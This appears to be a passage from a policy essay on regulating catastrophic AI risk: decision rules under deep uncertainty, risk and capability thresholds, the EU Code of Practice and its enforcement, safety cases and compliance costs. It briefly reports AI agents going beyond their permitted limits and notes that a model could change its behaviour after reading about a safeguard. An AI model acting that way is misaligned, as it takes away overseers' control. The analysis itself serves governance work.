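The climate economist William Nordhaus accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters. But he argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of uncertain situations do not meet. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) sets out the assumptions the theorem needs.

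One of Weitzman's assumptions is that the harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. Suppose deflecting an asteroid that might destroy humanity would cost $10 trillion. On this assumption, people should spend the money however small the probability, even if it were one divided by a number with a million zeros. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic. Total ruin can be extremely bad without being infinitely bad, and societies tolerate tiny risks of it when removing them would be extremely expensive.

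For the theorem to hold, the tail also has to be very fat compared with how strongly people dislike risk. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe declines were common, and output fell by more than half in about 1% of the cases. But the probability of larger declines fell quickly enough that, on his central figures, the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4 on the usual scale. Weitzman considered a value of 2 plausible.

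Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include any policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they do not affect the choice between policies, however large the expected loss. In the precaution example, only the 800 it would save affects the decision.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that the expected loss is infinite, but it is less convincing as reassurance. Nordhaus's 188 countries all had neighbours that could trade with them or send aid, so their history is weak evidence about a collapse that affects every country at once. Weitzman had also anticipated the objection about infinity, replying that any finite cap still leaves a very large number that depends on an arbitrary choice. *Testing the dismal theorem*, a later paper, reports that two of three widely used climate-economy models do not support the theorem, while the third does when analysts give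 future losses nearly as much weight as present ones. AI has no equally established models for such a test. Nordhaus, who mentions "robotic enslavement" alongside asteroids, still advises careful attention to extreme events.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Even if every loss is finite, one remote scenario can outweigh everything else in a calculation. At the low estimate of 0.01%, the expected loss without the precaution is 0.1. Adding a one-in-100,000 chance of losing a million raises it to 10.1, so 99% of the total comes from the new scenario. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises his victim a fortune tomorrow in return for his wallet today. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can promise a larger fortune to offset the doubt.

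Gardiner's remedy is to consider only plausible threats. Sunstein points out that an official who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has assigned it a low probability, even though the probability is supposed to be unknown. Weitzman objects to cut-offs that treat small, imprecise probabilities as exactly zero. Cut-offs are also easy to manipulate. If the cut-off were 0.01%, a company could split a danger with a probability of 0.05% into ten scenarios of 0.005% each and exclude them all from the assessment. Asking for evidence of each step leading to the harm works better, because it rules out unsupported threats like the one made by Pascal's mugger.

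Another remedy is to cap the size of the loss. If officials cap it at 1 million units, and a precaution that costs 1 unit would prevent four-fifths of it, the break-even probability is one in 800,000. They could then ignore any less likely scenario when deciding on that precaution. The cap is an ethical choice as well as a technical one. If officials count only deaths, the largest possible loss is everyone alive, about eight billion people. Arbel and colleagues think extinction would be far worse than the sum of those deaths, because it would also end everything that humanity might still achieve. On that view, any cap is hard to justify.

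Officials should also count the catastrophes that could follow from either choice. Suppose AI could stop a natural pandemic that would cost 1,000, but the precaution delays the necessary system. If there is a 0.05% chance of such a pandemic during the delay, the expected cost of the precaution rises from 1 to 1.5, and the break-even probability rises from 0.125% to about 0.19%. This is a modest correction for a regulator who uses expected value, but it reverses the decision for one who uses maximin, because the worst outcome is now 1,001 with the precaution and 1,000 without it. The maximin regulator would refuse the precaution even if the AI catastrophe were twenty times as likely as the pandemic. Maximin is therefore a poor guide whenever both options could end in disaster.

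Arbel and colleagues, who favour maximin for AI, respond to this problem by saying that governments could relax the rules if an asteroid or an exceptionally lethal pandemic threatened humanity. They accept that it might then be too late to develop the technology, but do not think this possibility justifies having no regulation at all. They also argue that caution keeps options open, because later generations can still speed up AI development, while nobody can reverse extinction. That is a good reason to give extinction extra weight, but delay can also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of people from a disease that AI would have cured.

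Claims about AI's benefits should meet the same standard of evidence as claims about its harms. Someone who claims that only advanced AI could stop a future pandemic should have to explain how, just like someone who claims that AI could start one.

### Resilience and irreversible loss

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the overarching approach to catastrophic risk should be resilience, which means preparing society to withstand whatever happens. They also call for research to reduce uncertainty, and warn that drastic interventions against superintelligent AI will make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. A summary of the essay, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), lists four kinds of resilience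 measure: protecting democratic institutions and civil society, building the technical and policy skills needed for defence, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking steps that assume people will keep control of it.

The most attractive precautions are those that help however AI develops, because they may be worthwhile even if the AI risk is zero. Better vaccine production, for example, would help against an epidemic from any source. Suppose the precaution in the example works equally well against natural epidemics of the same size, and that these have a probability of 0.13%. This exceeds the break-even probability of 0.125%, so the regulator should buy the precaution whatever the AI risk is. If the probability of natural epidemics were only 0.1%, the AI risk would have to add at least 0.025 percentage points to justify the cost. Other benefits therefore lower the AI risk needed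 to justify a precaution, but the regulator can do without an estimate of that risk only if those benefits cover the whole cost.

Resilience is also useful against slow harms. In a later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have made clearer that resilience has an important role in dealing with diffuse risks. But it can conflict with another of their goals, diffusion, which means the spread of AI into everyday use. Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, sum up his advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". If a hospital adopts scan-reading software quickly, its staff may lose the ability to read scans unaided, which they would need if the software failed.

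Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, puts more emphasis on dealing with harm afterwards. She argues that risk management cannot prevent harms nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns to use AI, so she prefers insurance and redress. This is reasonable for losses that money can repair, but compensation requires a survivor to receive it and someone who can pay. In the example, society loses 200 even with the precaution, and if those losses are deaths, insurance cannot undo them. Society could not recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.

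The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also describes a future that it presents as the median outcome, the middle of the range of possibilities. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that the important question is whether AI *might* transform human life more than any earlier technology. That criticism is correct for catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe has a 1% probability, the median outcome is that it doesn't happen, whether the loss would be 1,000 or a million.

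Building resilience is a good first step for a regulator who cannot estimate the risk, but it cannot replace prevention where the loss would be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about drastic interventions is a serious argument against halting AI development, but a much weaker one against a narrow measure such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

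## Setting thresholds and deciding what risk is acceptable

A regulator who has chosen a decision rule still has to turn it into something a developer can apply to a particular model. Most proposals use thresholds, values that trigger a duty once a model passes them. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare thresholds based on computing power, capability and risk itself. The last column of the table gives their recommended use for each.

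| Threshold | What it measures | What it misses | How a developer could game it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Better algorithms, specialised models, safeguards | Train just below the limit, then improve the model by other means | Picking out models for closer study |
| Capability | What the model can do in tests | How many people want to misuse it, and how well others can defend themselves | Test with weak prompts, few attempts or no tools | Triggering safeguards |
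| Risk | Estimated probability and severity of harm | Paths to harm that nobody has listed | Choose assumptions that give a low estimate | Helping to set capability thresholds |

Computing power is the easiest of the three to check, but the least directly related to the harm. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement included in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition by one of those experts, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the EU's compute threshold within a few years, most of which would no longer be among the most advanced.

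Capability thresholds are closer to the harm, but developers often word them loosely. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds that companies have published for cyberattacks. Microsoft's refers to "meaningful uplift" for a low-skilled attacker, and a company could dispute what counts as meaningful. Magic, a smaller developer, has a more precise threshold, which a model meets if it makes certain attacks at least ten times cheaper. OpenAI once suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an attacker's productivity, but later dropped that figure.

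Many companies also compare a new model with existing AI rather than with a world without AI. Suppose a company considers a 15% increase in successful attacks unacceptable, and each release raises the number by 10% over the previous one. No release breaches the threshold, but after ten releases there are 2.6 times as many successful attacks. With a fixed baseline, the company would see the cumulative increase, just as a hospital would see a gradual decline in its doctors' skills.

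### The aviation limit

American aviation guidance from 1988, which Koessler and colleagues cite, sets a limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours for each type of failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

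Nobody could check this limit by waiting for crashes. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion flight hours takes about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many.

Manufacturers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, which is within the limit. A shared cause could disable both, as in a reactor, so designers keep backup systems apart and regulators reject any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

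This works because engineers have failure records for the parts, the design stays the same until regulators approve a change, and investigators publish the causes of accidents. People also agree on what counts as a flight hour or a crash. AI could meet some of these conditions, since a regulator could count years of operation and recognise an epidemic. But a language model has no separate parts with known failure rates, companies keep connecting it to new tools, and attackers look for whatever the safeguards miss. Unlike a mechanical part, the model could also change its behaviour after reading about a safeguard.

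Even in aviation, regulators do not apply the one-in-a-billion limit to software design errors, because they accept that nobody can estimate how often such errors will cause a failure. Instead, they require stricter development and testing where a software failure would be more serious. This is probably a better precedent for AI than the numerical limit, though it also depends on someone judging the severity correctly. Boeing rated a malfunction in one of the 737 MAX's flight-control programs as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would correct it within seconds. The program relied on a single sensor at a time, and its malfunctions contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

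### What a risk threshold adds

Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds in principle because they directly concern harm to society. A limit expressed in deaths or dollars lets a regulator hold cyberattacks and epidemics to the same standard. It ties the risk estimate to a decision and leaves the company free to find the cheapest way to comply. A company that has committed to a limit in advance will also find it harder to declare afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

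Their main objection is that the estimates are still too unreliable. A general-purpose model also has too many effects for its developer to foresee or prevent them all, so a regulator has to specify which ones count. And a company that cannot change the limit has a reason to lower the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate. However, separate assessors may overlook that the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

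The moral choice is hard too, and other industries offer little guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The Dutch nuclear regulator allows accidents with ten times as many deaths only if they are a hundred times less likely. Extending its formula to 10,000 deaths gives a limit of one in 100 billion a year. Righetti estimates the probability of a deliberate epidemic of at least that size, without the AI advance, at 0.15%, so the total risk already far exceeds that limit. Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk caused by AI instead, and measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

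For now, they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions on the capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator lets AI add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic. In Righetti's main scenario, a ten-point rise in the share of graduates who could make a virus comes with a 0.85-point rise in that probability. If the added risk is proportional to the number of newly capable people, the limit allows AI to give this ability to only about 1.2 more graduates in every 100. Safeguards would have to be in place before a model gave that much help.

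This calculation produces a definite threshold, but one that is hard to test. The trial with novices could measure a difference only to within about seven percentage points. If one novice in twenty succeeded without AI, measuring the difference to within 1.2 points would take about 5,000 participants. A developer would have to use cheaper tests, such as written questions or single laboratory steps, and start the safeguards earlier to allow for the tests' errors.

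A regulator can also rely less on any single number. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A hundredfold range suits AI better than a single threshold because Righetti's 90% range for the epidemic is almost that wide. Koessler and colleagues also suggest milder consequences for crossing a threshold, such as further tests or a duty to notify the regulator.

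A limit's scope matters as much as its level. If twenty developers are each allowed to add 0.1 percentage points of risk, together they can add two percentage points. A limit on harm within twelve months would fit the business year, but Koessler and colleagues note that it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They also give an example of a limit that counts only direct harm, which leaves out workers displaced by AI. A regulator who adopted both restrictions would exclude most accumulative harm before anyone had estimated it.

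### A Bayesian network with three nodes

Jackson and colleagues object that many capability thresholds work as a yes-or-no test, although the same capability may be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another. They propose using Bayesian networks, in which each variable is a node with a table of probabilities and arrows show which variables influence others. The numbers below are invented.

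The first node represents whether a model writes phishing messages as well as an expert, and the second represents whether email filters are weak or strong. Analysts begin with a 40% probability that the model matches an expert and a 30% probability that the filters are weak. Arrows from both nodes lead to a third, which represents a large rise in successful phishing.

| Expert-level messages | Filters | Probability of a large rise |
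|---|---|---|
| Yes | Weak | 60% |
| Yes | Strong | 20% |
| No | Weak | 15% |
| No | Strong | 5% |

Weighting each row by its likelihood gives a 17.6% probability of a large rise. If the regulator's limit is 25%, the model passes. Tests then show that the model writes expert-level messages, which raises the probability to 32%, over the limit. If the developer also shows that the filters are strong, the probability falls to 20%. The regulator could therefore allow a release on condition that the filters are strong. A threshold based on capability alone would not identify this option.

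Analysts can also reason from an outcome to its likely cause. If a large rise occurred and nobody had tested the model, the probability that it wrote expert-level messages would increase from 40% to 73%.

Jackson and colleagues would fill in real tables by combining test results, records of attacks and expert elicitation. For message quality, they cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links from a fully automated phishing system. The rate was about the same for messages from human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing messages. The number of attacks is harder to use. An industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but AI can't account for the whole increase because the period began well before ChatGPT.

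The method depends heavily on the tables. If the 60% in the example were 30%, the probability after the test would be 23%, and the model would pass even without proof of strong filters, so one expert's guess could decide the outcome. Larger networks need many more guesses, since a yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 probabilities unless analysts simplify it. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data are scarce, that industry reports may exaggerate threats and that somebody has to keep the network up to date. There is also no set of known intolerable cases to check the network against. Jackson and colleagues do not propose a definitive threshold, and they think society, rather than statistics, should determine what level is intolerable.

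### The EU Code of Practice as a procedure

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that have signed the voluntary Code. Its safety chapter sets out the following procedure, with the wording from Zacherl's edition:

1. The developer identifies the systemic risks of its model and writes scenarios for each.
2. It models how each risk could lead to harm, using methods that are "at least state-of-the-art".
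3. It estimates probability and severity. The estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate".
4. It defines acceptance criteria, normally as tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.
5. It adds a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk".
6. It goes ahead only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise it has to add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, and assess it again.
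7. It sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining its decision.

This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended. Anderljung, one of the three, was a vice-chair in the drafting. Capability tiers are the main basis for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and developers may add risk estimates to them.

The sixth step links the assessment to a decision, which many process rules fail to do. But the phrase "determined to be acceptable" does not specify who makes that determination, and in practice the developer writes the criteria, applies them and judges the result. A company could set its tiers so high that no model would reach them for years. It would have to justify those tiers to the AI Office, but the Code contains no maximum probability or number of deaths to compare them with.

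The Code makes some allowance for slow harms. Developers must draw on a list of examples that includes public mental health, democratic processes and concentration of power. If capability tiers don't suit such a risk, developers may define other criteria, perhaps a limit on how much users' reliance on a chatbot may grow. They can still exclude a harm that falls outside the legal definition of systemic risk.

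### What "state of the art" requires

The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", where best practice means whatever the providers of these models accept as best. A developer therefore has to go beyond what providers already accept, but the definition doesn't specify which method of risk modelling qualifies, and experts have not agreed on one.

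The phrase can still have some effect if it is read as a duty to give reasons. Developers must be able to show the AI Office why they chose a particular method. SaferAI has published models of nine types of cyberattack, so a developer that merely labels its cyber risk "moderate" should have to explain why it did not try something similar. No comparable models exist for loss of control, so a developer could reasonably describe that risk in words, but it should then say how uncertain its judgement is and use a larger safety margin. The Code's preamble supports this reading, because it invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess.

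The AI Office needs staff who can tell a poor method from a good one. The experts who led the drafting wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and said its recruitment compared poorly with that of Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

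The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one group of requests covered safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release, and went to companies that the Commission has not named. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security, which seems to merge the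 two groups.

The Commission took a harder tone after OpenAI's agents went beyond their permitted limits. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). This testing could matter more than the threat of a recall, because a regulator that can only read a developer's test results will struggle to notice weak testing.

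Outsiders can also supply evidence, but their options differ. The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, as the Code's drafters had asked. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer. The public complaints tool, however, does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A biologist who finds that a model gives dangerous advice, but has no professional link to its developer, could not use that tool to report a breach of the developer's systemic-risk duties.

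### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its own platform is safe, and showing that it follows a list of general rules is not enough.

For a frontier model, the main claim might be that its release adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic. The developer could argue that the model can't teach the laboratory work, or that its safeguards stop people from getting the instructions. Trials with novices would test the first argument, and determined attempts to defeat the safeguards would test the second. The developer should also say what would prove the main claim wrong. The Code requires something like a short safety case, since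 developers must explain why the risk is acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

Koessler and colleagues mention safety cases as a way for regulators to check risk estimates. Safety cases also make it possible to challenge an argument that contains no reliable number. Their weakness is that the people who write them want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and had missed serious dangers. A regulator could guard against this by paying an independent team to write a case that an AI model is not safe enough.

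### Who sets the limit and who must prove it

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set risk thresholds, because the harm would fall on people outside the company. Developers know more about their models, which qualifies them to supply evidence but not to decide what risk of death other people should bear. Governments also have intelligence about possible attackers that developers lack. It is probably best for legislators to choose the tolerable level of risk in public and for a technical regulator to translate it into capability thresholds. Legislators may be reluctant to call any number of deaths tolerable, but if they don't set a level, each company will set its own in private.

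The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose the limit on the probability of an epidemic is 1% a year and credible estimates run from 0.15% to 13%. On this evidence, a developer that must show the risk is below the limit cannot release its model, but if the regulator must instead show the risk is above the limit, it cannot stop the release.

In the EU, a developer has to justify its decision, but it doesn't need the Commission's approval before selling a model. It normally submits its report by the day of release, though the AI Office can let it send the full version up to 15 business days later. After that, the Commission has to justify restricting the model. This arrangement is sensible for harm that officials can stop once they see it, but it offers much less protection against an epidemic, because nobody can recall instructions that an attacker has already copied.

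A law could instead assign the burden of proof by capability. Below a certain tier, a developer could release its model unless the regulator showed that it was too dangerous. Above that tier, the developer would first have to persuade the regulator that the model was safe enough, as a drug company does with a new drug. An imperfect threshold could still work, because it would only determine who has to produce the evidence, not whether the model is safe.

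Requiring proof of safety before sale does not work for slow harms, because no supplier can show how its software will affect doctors' skills over ten years. A health ministry could instead let a hospital keep using the software only if regular tests showed that its doctors could still read scans without it.

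## Weighing compliance costs and lost innovation

A rule is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes. The costs of paperwork and audits are the easiest to estimate. Companies may also release products late or not at all, and small firms may stay out of the market, which may benefit large ones. Patients may wait longer for software that can detect their tumours. Researchers have estimated several of these effects, but mostly for rules that cover thousands of ordinary businesses, and their estimates often don't apply well to a few frontier developers.

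### Paperwork and audits under the AI Act

Before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission paid for a cost study, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Renda, Arroyo and colleagues estimated the cost of meeting the Act's main requirements for a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks, estimated how many minutes each would take and valued the time at €32 an hour, which came to about €11,000 a year. A fifth of a full-time post added €12,800, security testing €5,000 and extra data €500. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost.

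Many firms already do some of this work, and accounting for that lowered the figure to €18,629, or 11%. But most experts at the team's workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling that rate would raise the 17% figure to 31%.

Some firms would also need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures that an outside body audits. The team estimated that setting one up and getting one product approved would cost a company of 100 people €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year, if it had no such system already. Much of this cost doesn't depend on the firm's size, so smaller firms would pay more per employee. By the study's formula, the first-year cost per employee would be roughly €2,600 to €4,000 for a firm of 100 and €17,700 to €25,200 for a firm of ten.

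*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, soon made headlines with a much larger cost estimate of €31 billion over five years. It also predicted almost 20% less investment in AI. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission called the estimate flawed but the think tank stood by it.

CEPS, which led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since the study's higher forecast of EU investment in AI for 2021 to 2025 totals €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion. If 10% of systems are high-risk, as the study assumed, its cost estimates for the same five years total €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with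 the cost of checking that products comply.

CEPS was right about the total but less convincing about small firms. It objected to Mueller's figure of up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product, suggesting that he had added the set-up cost to the first year's maintenance. The study adds the same two costs and gets an upper figure of €401,450 for a firm of 100 people. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought it misleading to include the cost of quality systems because most AI companies already have them. But according to the study, many firms in lightly regulated industries would probably need a new one.

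The total depends most on how many systems count as high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15%. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, challenged the 10% assumption in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* because he found the Act's definition broad. In 2023, the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 business systems and found that 18% were high-risk and another 40% were unclear. If all the unclear ones counted, the €2.4 billion total would become €14 billion. A vague definition can therefore raise compliance costs, because a firm that can't tell whether it is covered may have to prepare as if it were.

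All of these are forecasts, not records of what firms paid. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE has since put the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year (The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*), but its members would benefit from lighter rules.

### What a frontier developer would pay

None of these figures describes a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) comes closer, estimating that compliance for general-purpose models costs 0.07% to 1.34% of the capital cost of building one. It assumes five full-time staff for three months at San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation after the model fails the first. The analysis used a draft from the European Parliament, so complying with the final law may cost more or less.

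For a $1 billion model, those percentages come to between $0.7 million and $13.4 million. If fifteen companies each released four such models a year and paid the higher amount for each, the annual total would be about $800 million.

Official estimates for American state laws are of limited help. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) analysed a version of S.B. 53 that still required audits, a requirement legislators removed before passing the bill. California's privacy regulator has estimated the cost of rules for businesses, such as employers and lenders, that let software make important decisions about people. After narrowing its draft in 2025, it put the first-year cost at $143 million, down from $834 million, mostly because far fewer businesses would have to comply. Those figures don't carry over to developers of frontier models.

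CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice. A developer that already publishes a safety framework will pay little to comply with such a law, but the law will also remove little risk unless it stops the developer from abandoning the framework later. Illinois went further by requiring outside audits, so its law should cost more and may reduce risk more.

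### Products that arrive late

Renda and colleagues called delayed market entry a major opportunity cost but did not estimate it. For a frontier developer, it could easily exceed the cost of the paperwork. If a new model would earn $200 million a month more than the one it replaces, a month's delay would cost about fifteen times the $13.4 million above.

Regulation can also delay or interrupt users' access to AI products. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July while privacy regulators asked questions. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after action by the country's privacy regulator. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the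 first two working days and then recovered. More Italians also began using tools that get around internet blocks. A national restriction may therefore disrupt users less than it first appears to, but it may also protect them less because they can get around it.

The loss can be more serious when the product would have made people safer. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women (Hernström et al., 2025), breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. At those rates, a health service that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 fewer cancers without the software. Not all of those women would come to harm, because later screening would catch some of the tumours and others might never become dangerous. Still, delaying the software would harm some women, who have no say in the rule.

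Testing a hospital's doctors every year lets patients get the AI software at once, while a rule that required proof of long-term safety first would make them wait.

A frontier model that finds flaws in software can help defenders as well as attackers, so withholding it from everyone leaves those flaws unrepaired. A restricted release that gives defenders access first preserves more of the benefit.

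### What happened after the GDPR

The best evidence on innovation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They found that the law caused about a third of the apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps halved in the following quarters. Many of the lost apps had few users. The fall in new apps matters more because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. They estimated that this fall would reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

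Other studies found smaller effects in the same direction. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that young EU technology firms attracted fewer deals and less money than American ones. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) found that EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms two years after GDPR took effect.

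Large companies also gained market share. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside services that more than 27,000 websites used, such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer of them for EU visitors. They mostly kept the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, which mostly benefited Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018 but lasted in advertising.

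These studies measure the GDPR's costs but not the value of better privacy, so they can't show whether the law was a mistake. But they do show that a rule can discourage people from starting companies, a loss that compliance surveys would miss.

The GDPR covers almost any firm that handles personal data in the EU, including a two-person app company. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are the ones that most resemble the GDPR. Renda and colleagues cite an estimate that a firm of 100 people would pay €33,000 to €49,500 to comply with the GDPR. They estimate that a firm with no quality system would pay €264,400 to €401,450 in the first year to comply with the AI Act for one high-risk product. Some companies told them they might avoid making regulated AI.

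The evidence that compliance costs deter innovation is much weaker for frontier AI laws, because a company that can raise $1 billion to train a model is unlikely to abandon it because of $13 million in compliance costs. The evidence would become relevant again if the duties also applied to small companies that adapt someone else's model.

### How costs changed the AI Act

The European Union's high-risk duties for sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them by sixteen months, to December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. In the law's preamble, the EU explains that technical standards and national authorities were late, that the burden was heavier than expected, and that keeping the old date risked a significant rise in costs.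 It did not justify the delay by finding that these systems were less dangerous than it had thought.

Much of the extra cost therefore came from the EU's own delays. Without standards, each company would have had to work out for itself what the law required, and perhaps redo the work when the standards appeared, so postponement was a reasonable response.

The Omnibus also made permanent changes, such as letting all small and medium-sized firms use a simpler form of quality management previously available only to the very smallest. The Commission expected to save companies at least €225 million a year by extending such concessions to slightly larger firms, according to Eunews (2025). The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a figure of up to €5 billion in savings by 2029, but this covers a wider package of digital laws, not just changes to the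 AI Act.

Some of the protection lost to the sixteen-month delay will not return when the duties begin in December 2027. A supplier that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before then can keep selling the same type without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The delay gives suppliers time to bring more systems under this exemption.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty relevant to slow harms. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, because legislators thought the stricter duty too burdensome, especially for smaller firms. The old duty was one of the few that applied to every hospital and ministry using AI, although it would not have preserved a doctor's ability to read scans unaided. The Omnibus did not change the timetable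 for frontier developers' duties.

### Which risks the cut-offs exempt

A compliance cost of $2 million a year is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. S.B. 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which spares the firms least able to afford them. Compute thresholds also limit the burden, because few companies can pay for the largest training runs.

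But a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. A small company may build a specialised biological model, or remove the safeguards from a large model whose weights are public. Efficient training can also keep a capable model below the compute thresholds in regulation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that competed with leading American ones when it came out in December 2024, had 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

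*California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. Waiting to legislate is sensible only if officials can spot such models in time, which is difficult when their developers don't have to report anything.

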